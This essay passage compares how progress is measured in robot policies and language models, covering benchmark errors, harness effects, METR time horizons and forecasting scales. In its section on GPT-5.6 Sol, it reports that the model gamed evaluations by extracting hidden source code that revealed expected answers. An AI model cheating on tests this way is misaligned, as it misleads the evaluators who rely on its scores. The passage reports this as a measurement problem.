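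*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) shows that it can be hard to define which system is being measured. In one arrangement, Astra supervises a copy of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo. Across 50 runs, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. On sorting objects by a spoken-style instruction, this hybrid scored 38, while Astra alone scored 60. An index would have to list Astra, π0.5 and the hybrid separately. *JustRUA* (2026) reports that ready-made skills and self-written code are not equally useful to Astra, so an index might also need separate entries for the same model using different commands.

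Recent projects have supplied some of the missing overlap by running many models through one test. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares several general-purpose models on RoboColiseum, and a team at Anthropic ran 12 models on 40 LIBERO tasks in July. Linking results across tests also requires running the same unchanged system on several of them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the early Astra reports, each of which covers only particular benchmarks or settings. Playground has tried to provide a single scale with an index that gives a policy's odds of beating π0, but the field has not adopted it.

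A small index combining RoboLab and RoboArena scores would already be possible for policies trained on DROID's demonstrations. Both benchmarks run such policies without fine-tuning them on the test tasks, and five policies, including the newer DreamZero, now have scores on both. The two sets of results don't match perfectly, since DreamZero was near the top of RoboArena in mid-2026 but scores slightly below π0.5 on RoboLab. The index would also cover only one arm at a table. Physical trials of AMP1 under RoboArena's rules would be especially valuable, because they would test whether the largest gain on any of these leaderboards also appears outside the simulator.

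## Are language-model trends really better measured?

One objection to the comparison with robotics is that language-model trends don't meet the standard either. Language-model benchmarks contain faulty questions, saturate quickly and give different scores when testers change the surrounding software. Evidence from 2026 supports much of this objection, especially for the newest models.

### Faulty questions and different harnesses

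SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A computer marks each solution by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 correctly could score 84% or less. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A model that remembers the expected solution may pass a faulty test that a different correct solution would fail.

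Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its set of very hard math problems. In June 2026, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, but the two scores come from different versions. Errors can't explain such a large rise, though they could easily explain a gap of a few points between two similar models.

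A language model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the task and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

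METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, much as robotics teams prepare their policies before a test. In January 2026, METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new software to check how much the software affected the results. GPT-4o's time horizon was 35% shorter with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer. Some of this difference was chance. On the enlarged set of tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons with both.

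### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR counts runs that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
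|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The longest horizon is about 24 times the shortest. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The simulated mug task had a similar problem, because the score depended heavily on whether the mugs had to stay in place.

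METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't use the judgement as new evidence for the trend.

### How long would the task take a person?

METR's scale also depends on knowing how long people need for each task. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. When it enlarged its task suite, the number of these long tasks more than doubled, but the number with measured times fell from six to five.

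In a March analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of the task-time estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at 12 hours could easily take three. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's time helps to put it in that group. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

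The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours. It fell because the failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

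A small number of tasks can also change an estimate a lot. A December 2025 post, *how to game the metr plot*, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 were. Developers could see the topics of these tasks and improve their scores by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. Opus 4.6's horizon later fell by 40% when METR left out its publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

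Few suitable tasks are left, so estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

In their October study, Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether human time is a good measure of task difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could do it. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, human time barely predicted difficulty. For several systems with horizons in or near that range, Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. They also found that 29% of the 228 tasks lacked valid human times.

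### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Even a precise time horizon can be a poor guide to how well models do work unlike the test tasks. In November, METR added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with AI's success on tasks inside two companies. It estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long in Google's data and 16 minutes long in OpenAI's. The horizons implied by benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

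These ratios overstate how much AI performance drops outside the benchmark. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. He also estimates the benchmark horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores and adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But a gap this large is still a reason not to treat a METR horizon as the length of task an AI can do in an office. Robotics has the same problem when a policy succeeds on LIBERO's layouts but fails after somebody moves the bottle.

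### Why the growth rate survives

Most of these faults affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several kinds of error in the human times. These errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

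The post identifies one bias that could change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy tasks. Later models would then seem to improve more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. When they rated each system's ability without converting the rating into human time, the ratings rose almost exactly as METR's horizons do.

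The growth is also much larger than the uncertainty at either end. In METR's January figures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes two years later. Even if GPT-4's true value was at the top of its 95% interval and Opus 4.5's was at the bottom, the horizon would have grown 23-fold. The intervals don't include errors in human times, but an error common to all tasks would affect both models.

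On the robot benchmark Table30, by contrast, a difference in setup can change results as much as a year of progress. The best policy's odds of success roughly tripled in a year, but π0.5's odds were 3.4 times as high with a separate network for each task as with one network for many. A plot that mixed the two setups could therefore show a year's progress where there was none, or hide real progress.

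### Running old models on a new test

When METR enlarged its task suite, it could test old models on the new tasks. The table shows how the results changed for five of the 14 models it reran, with all horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | Enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
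| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's old suite showed about 4.0 doublings from the later GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the enlarged suite showed about 5.9. If METR had tested only GPT-5 on the enlarged suite and kept GPT-4's old score, its chart would have shown 4.7 doublings, and nobody could have told how much of that increase came from better models and how much from different tasks.

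Because METR ran both models again, it could measure how much the choice of tasks affected the trend. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 with the new test. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them. Rerunning old models therefore doesn't establish which growth rate is right, though it does keep a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the models.

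Some corrections don't require running the models again. For its March correction, METR recalculated every model's horizon from stored results, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Outsiders can reanalyze the results too. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data to test some of METR's assumptions, as did ErnestScribbler.

Roboticists can sometimes do the same. They can rescore an old video under a new rule or load π0's published network onto a new arm. But to test the winner of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge on a new task, they need the robot in working order, its software, and people who can run it. Someone may have replaced its motors or used its parts for another machine. Robot trials also take much more labour. METR typically runs about 1,000 attempts per model, or about 14,000 for 14 models. At 2.4 minutes of labour per trial, the same number of robot trials would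 take 560 hours.

### When the old model is gone

Language models also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier horizons. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been near the frontier. METR had to test o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 with its old software because OpenAI was about to withdraw them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old estimates, so METR's trend since 2019 still combines results from two suites.

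Independent testers may be unable to repeat a test even when the model is available. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Developers of closed models also control who can run them and for how long. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

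A published robot policy is more likely to remain available for retesting than a closed language model. Anyone can keep a copy of π0.5 and run it in ten years, but only OpenAI can decide whether GPT-4 remains available. If OpenAI deletes its copies, nobody will be able to retest GPT-4 on a corrected benchmark.

### Degree and kind

Faulty marking, saturation and careful preparation by developers affect both fields. Robotics has fewer trials and far fewer systems with scores on several tests, but these are differences of degree. Repeated runs of a language model also add less information than their number implies. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so running a model again on the same task often repeats the first result. The same may be true of running a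 robot again in the same kitchen.

Unlike a physical robot test, a software test can be an exact copy of an earlier one. If the model, tasks and harness are all files, a tester can change one and keep the others the same. With a physical robot, the arm, the table and the towel are part of the test. A laboratory can replace them with very similar ones, but it can't restore the old ones to their original condition for a new test.

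A test is easier to repeat exactly if it runs entirely in software, whether it measures a language model or a robot. A laboratory can rerun an old policy in the LIBERO simulation as exactly as METR can rerun an old model on a programming task. METR can't repeat its human timings with the same people, though, because they have already seen the tasks. A language model that controls a robot arm also needs a physical test. Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra and the harness could repeat its ARC-AGI-3 run, but repeating its bowl-stacking trials would also require the arms, the bowls and the table.

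## How does poor measurement distort an extrapolated trend?

Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher correctly in 12 of 20 trials one year, and the next year's model does so in 16 of 20. The success rate has risen from 60% to 80%, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 99%. The answer can range from eleven months to more than four years, depending only on the scale the forecaster uses to draw the trend line. Small samples and unnoticed changes in the test add further errors, some much larger.

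### Three lines through two points

To extend the series, the forecaster has to assume that something stays constant from year to year.

| Constant from year to year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gain of 20 percentage points | 100% | – | – | – | 0.95 years |
| The factor by which the odds of success grow | 91.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 3.3 years |
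| The share of failures eliminated | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 4.3 years |

Extrapolating the robot's success rate in a straight line assumes that the last failures are no harder to remove than the first. The line would reach an impossible 120% after two years, so it can only be useful for short extrapolations in the middle of the scale.

The second line is straight in log-odds, the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The odds of success grew from 1.5 to 4, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the time needed is

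(ln 99 − ln 4) / (ln 4 − ln 1.5) = 3.21 / 0.98 = 3.3 years

This assumes that the robot's capability grows at a steady pace while the difficulty of the task stays the same.

The third line assumes that engineers fix the same share of the remaining problems every year. Failures fell by half, from 40% to 20%, and getting from 20% to 1% takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 more halvings. The log-odds line rises faster because the odds of success increased both as failures fell and as successes grew. Near 100%, successes can hardly grow, so failures would have to shrink by a factor of almost 2.7 a year to stay on that line.

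A third year of data would easily rule out the straight line in percentage points. It would barely help to choose between the other two trends, because distinguishing 91.4% from 90% takes more than 3,000 trials.

Leet and colleagues fitted their trend for general-purpose models on another scale, the logarithm of the score, which assumes that the score grows by a constant percentage. On the dishwasher series, that method predicts 99% in nine months, even sooner than the straight line does. They followed METR's approach, but METR applied it to task length, which has no maximum, while a score cannot exceed 100%.

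The difference matters for their result. If the best score had followed their fitted curve for the 12 weeks before it reached 48.4%, it would have started at about 16%. The score would reach 100% in another eight weeks if it stayed on that curve, but would take about four months to reach 90% on a log-odds line through the same two points.

### Twenty trials or a thousand

The standard error of the yearly gain in log-odds depends on the number of successes and failures in each year:

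√(1/12 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4) = 0.72

The measured gain is 0.98, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 2.40. At the top of this range, the robot would reach 99% success in 16 months, while at the bottom it is getting worse. Even an unchanged robot with a true success rate of 70% would, by chance, gain four or more successes from one year to the next about one time in nine.

With 1,000 trials a year and the same success rates, the interval for the gain narrows to between 0.78 and 1.18. If we treat the current level of 80% as exact, the forecast arrival is 2.7 to 4.1 years away. Allowing for error in that level too widens the range to about 2.6 to 4.3 years.

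The extra trials don't show which scale is right. The same 1,000 trials give a range of 3.6 to 5.5 years for the yearly halving of failures and 0.8 to 1.2 years for the straight line. All these ranges also assume a constant pace, which two points can't test.

### Errors that more trials do not remove

If a measurement error changes between the two years, the change looks like progress or decline, whereas a constant error mostly shifts the level of the series. The table shows how several such changes would affect a log-odds forecast. The robot really improved from 60% to 80% on the original tasks in the first three rows and didn't improve at all in the last two.

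| What changed in the second year | Reported success rates | Forecast for 99% | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60%, 80% | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Easier tasks doubled the odds of success | 60%, 89% | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Harder tasks halved the odds of success | 60%, 67% | 13.6 years | 4.0 years |
| The developer published the best of three test runs | 60%, 69% | About 9 years | No progress to extrapolate |
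| A person secretly rescued half of the failed trials | 60%, 80% | 3.3 years | No progress to extrapolate |

Switching to easier tasks makes the forecast too early, and switching to harder ones makes it too late. In the table, the correct forecasts apply the robot's true pace to the new tasks. Compared with these, the easier tasks bring the forecast forward by about a year, while the harder ones delay it by almost ten years because the forecaster divides the remaining distance by a very small measured gain. RoboArena is prone to this error because its evaluators choose the tasks.

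Publishing only the best runs leads forecasters to expect progress too early, and the effect is worst if the selection becomes stricter over time. Plotting only record scores is also a form of selection, because luck helps a model set a record. When Leet and colleagues resampled their trials, Gemini 4 Argon kept its narrow record in 45% of the resamples, and the estimated doubling times in those were around 53 days. In the other 55%, the estimates centred on 42 days.

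Saturation makes progress look slower than it is as scores approach the maximum, so forecasts come out too late. Suppose 5% of the dishwasher trials are impossible because a plate lies out of the robot's reach, which caps its overall score at 95%. If the robot keeps improving at the same pace on the other trials, its overall score will be 93.2% after two more years and 94.4% after three. A forecaster using only those two scores would then expect it to take more than eight further years to reach 99%, even though the robot would already succeed in 99.4% of the possible trials.

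A new camera, gripper or control program can raise or lower a robot's score. *JustRUA* reports a large gain on RoboDojo's simulated tasks with the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The team kept all earlier camera images in the model's history and stopped each arm movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again. They also gave the model estimated distances and let it calculate coordinates with code. The score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 and the success rate from 22.5% to 43.3%, though the 22.5% comes from the full test and the 43.3% from a smaller set of 111 trials. The odds of success grew by a factor of about 2.6, almost the same as the dishwasher robot's gain in a year. A buyer would benefit from this improvement, but a forecaster who credited it to a new model would expect too large a gain from the next one.

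Omidi, Leva and Vaughan found that pausing the world during a robot's delays overstated its success with moving objects by up to 23 points (*Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing*, 2026). They then had a real arm catch a rolling ball after a 0.2-second delay. For a chosen set of 35 attempts, a prediction model that ignored the delay gave a 99% chance of success, but the arm succeeded in 63% of them.

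Unreported help leads forecasters to expect progress too early, and withdrawing that help leads them to expect it too late. If a robot scored 80% with help one year, when it would have scored 60% alone, and then scored 80% alone the next year, its record would look flat even though it had improved. According to *Physical AI*, a simple success rate can also hide retries, wrong placements and excessive force.

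### One per cent of failures, a hundred times over

A robot that succeeds at 99% of individual steps will finish only 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming every step must succeed and failures are independent. To finish 99% of these jobs, it would need to succeed at 99.99% of steps.

Steady progress on the steps of a job produces an uneven curve for the whole job. If a job has 100 steps and the failure rate per step starts at 4% and halves every year, the share of jobs completed rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% in successive years. A forecaster who saw only the first result might think the job out of reach. One who drew a straight line through 37% and 61% would expect 99% within 1.6 years of the 61% result, but it would take 5.6 years.

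Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's software tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This model fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It implies that the task length an agent can handle 99% of the time is about one seventieth of the length it can handle half the time. Epoch AI gets one hundredth by extending METR's curve beyond its reliable data.

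Going from one seventieth of the length to the full length takes about six doublings of the time horizon. That would take about four years at the seven-month doubling time METR had found when Ord wrote, and about ten years at Tesla's pace of about 20 months. If the doubling time is unknown, we can't estimate how long it will take to get from a robot that usually works to one that almost always does.

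A robot can still complete a task after an error if it notices the error. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 robot benchmarks. They had it state its intention with every action, such as grasping a certain cup, and then judged whether the action had achieved it. Half of the successful trials contained at least one failed action. Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions, and from 57.7% by the end of the trial.

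With a 57.7% recovery rate, 0.42% of steps in the 100-step job would end in a lasting failure, and the robot would finish 65% of jobs instead of 37%. It would finish 54% if it had only ten actions to recover each time, and 90% if its recovery rate were 90%. This calculation treats recoveries as independent and may overstate the robot's success. Trials with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for trials with none, so a recovered error may still use up time or leave the objects in a worse place. Astra also did the judging, although its verdicts closely matched people's on a sample of 400 actions.

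Failures can also cluster. A robot that never fails in half of all kitchens and fails at 2% of steps in the rest still averages 99% success per step, but it finishes 57% of 100-step jobs. In METR's data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests two possible explanations: people may be better at correcting mistakes, or the average may combine people of different ability.

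### What does a missing trend imply?

Tests with 20 trials a year usually miss fast progress, so the lack of robot trends is not a good reason to forecast slow progress until somebody measures fast progress. If the dishwasher robot's true success rate rose from 60% to 80%, such a test would find a statistically significant gain less than a third of the time. Someone who thought a gain of this size and no gain equally likely should raise the probability of no gain only to about 57% after a test finds nothing significant.

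Low scores on household tasks are better evidence for slow progress. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* takes its headline from the 12.4% result on BEHAVIOR-1K. That score shows that robots can't yet do long household jobs, but not how quickly they are improving at them.

Another argument for slow forecasts is that robots need data that people must collect by hand. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields, so computing power doesn't seem to be limiting them. This is consistent with a shortage of data, but it also means that developers could scale up quickly if they found another source.

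Missing trends could also hide fast progress, or a trend in today's robot policies could miss a jump from elsewhere. ameliakmichael makes this case in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026. Robot policies mostly use small, older vision-language models, which are already good enough at recognising objects and reading instructions, so new general-purpose models bring little immediate benefit. But above some level of capability, such models might control robots themselves, build much more realistic simulators or extract usable training data from ordinary video. Extrapolating from the current method would then underestimate progress. ameliakmichael concedes that robots may simply need more physical data, and that coding agents had not yet sped up robotics much.

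A few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra provided a test of the first route. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same controls. Each model ran 2,100 trials, so chance can't explain the gap.

The size of this jump depends on which systems are compared. The success rate grew about 25-fold among general-purpose models, but the record across all systems rose only from 19.34%, held by a specialised VLA called DM0.5, to Astra's 22.48%. Astra succeeded in 60% of trials at arranging number tiles into the largest number, where the best specialised policy reached 4.7%. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59.3% of trials.

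The first tests may have understated what Astra could do. In *JustRUA*, improved control software raised Astra's score on precision tasks from 12.7 to 29.1, above DM0.5's 24.8, though on the smaller set of trials. This supports the view that a new kind of system can improve quickly once engineers learn how to use it.

Results on harder tasks support the view that progress is slow. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three leading models on 25 realistic simulated jobs, and none completed any of them. At least one model succeeded on 44% of 25 easier tasks. Models succeeded less often when the robot had more joints to control. Other results don't clearly support either fast or slow progress. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that models directly controlling an arm completed 0–5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, while *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports 20.0%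 for models that set the joint angles themselves. Joining these two figures would give a steep trend, but they aren't comparable because the tasks and control methods differ.

In the study by Du and colleagues, most of Astra's failed actions were physical, such as poor grasps, and only 0.2% came from choosing the wrong object, category or order. This suggests that a better understanding of instructions would fix little, but the true share of such mistakes could be higher because the study judged each action against Astra's own stated intention. If Astra decided to pick up the wrong cup and did so, the action counted as a success.

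Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between commands because balancing a four-legged robot directly would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds. An arm on a fixed base can stay still between commands, so the delay affects it much less. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects that delays and unreliability can be overcome. He also thinks the main change may be many existing robots gaining some ability at once through a software update, rather than any one robot becoming much better. A chart of the best success rate would miss most of that change.

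The evidence doesn't justify assuming either reading by default. The missing trends don't rule out fast progress, but they aren't evidence for it. Astra's results show that a jump can happen, which doesn't mean the next one will remove the failures that separate an 80% success rate from a 99% one.

### How published forecasts choose their measure

Few published robotics forecasts extrapolate a measured capability. The trend for general-purpose models is the clearest exception. Most other forecasts avoid choosing a scale, which has drawbacks.

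jacobrintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, predicts that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, and calls the available tests primitive. The justification is a list of inputs that developers can increase. For instance, the robot maker 1X used 900 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint and 70 hours of teleoperation, and the post expects that some such inputs could grow more than 100-fold within the year. To get from there to 90%, one needs a rule connecting data to failures. If failures followed a scaling law with an exponent of 0.3, 100 times as much data would cut them to a quarter, enough to take a robot from 60% to 90%. With an exponent of 0.1, it would reach only 75%. The post gives no such rule, and doesn't say which tasks count. In November, the best success rate on Table30 was only about 70%.

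Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, use Epoch AI's five stages instead of a trend. Their evidence sometimes lacks the numbers that a trend would need. For example, one video of a robot inserting earphones into their case was sped up by varying amounts, so they could only estimate how slow the robot was. In their later study of robot production, Denain and Rivière assume a large leap in capabilities and ask how fast factories could respond. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on any capability measure, but it also doesn't predict when the leap will come.

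Other forecasts predict dated events. One example is the survey question about coffee in three unfamiliar homes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews predictions he made eight years earlier and adds new ones on humanoids and self-driving cars. Anyone can check such a forecast, but there is little warning that it is going wrong until the date arrives.

### A procedure for forecasters

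A forecaster who had to predict when the dishwasher robot will reach 99% could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the event.** The definition should cover the dishes, the kitchens, the time limit and the amount of human help allowed. It also limits what the forecast can be used for. Epoch AI notes that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have credited computers of the early 1990s with hour-long or day-long tasks.
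2. **Keep the tasks fixed and retest an old policy every year.** If the old policy's score changes by more than chance allows, the test has changed. At 2.4 minutes per trial, 1,000 trials take 40 hours.
3. **Track several indicators.** Besides the success rate for the whole job, these should include failures per step, the share of failures from which the robot recovers alone, minutes of human help and speed. If failures per step are halving, a flat score for the whole job is no reason to expect a standstill.
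4. **State the scale, and use at least two.** With 1,000 trials a year, the log-odds line and the halving of failures together give a range of about two and a half to five and a half years.
5. **Widen the range for changes of pace.** A new method that tripled the odds of success at once would bring the log-odds date forward by about 1.1 years, and a year without progress would push it back by one. Forecasting a past year from the years before it shows how wide the range should have been.
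6. **Write down which results would change the forecast.** Both lines predict about 90% next year. In 1,000 trials, a result below 85% or above 95% would be hard to reconcile with either. For the possibility of a jump, the forecaster could watch whether a general-purpose model starts to complete some of the 25 realistic jobs that all three models failed, and whether it can repeat them on a physical robot without pauses.
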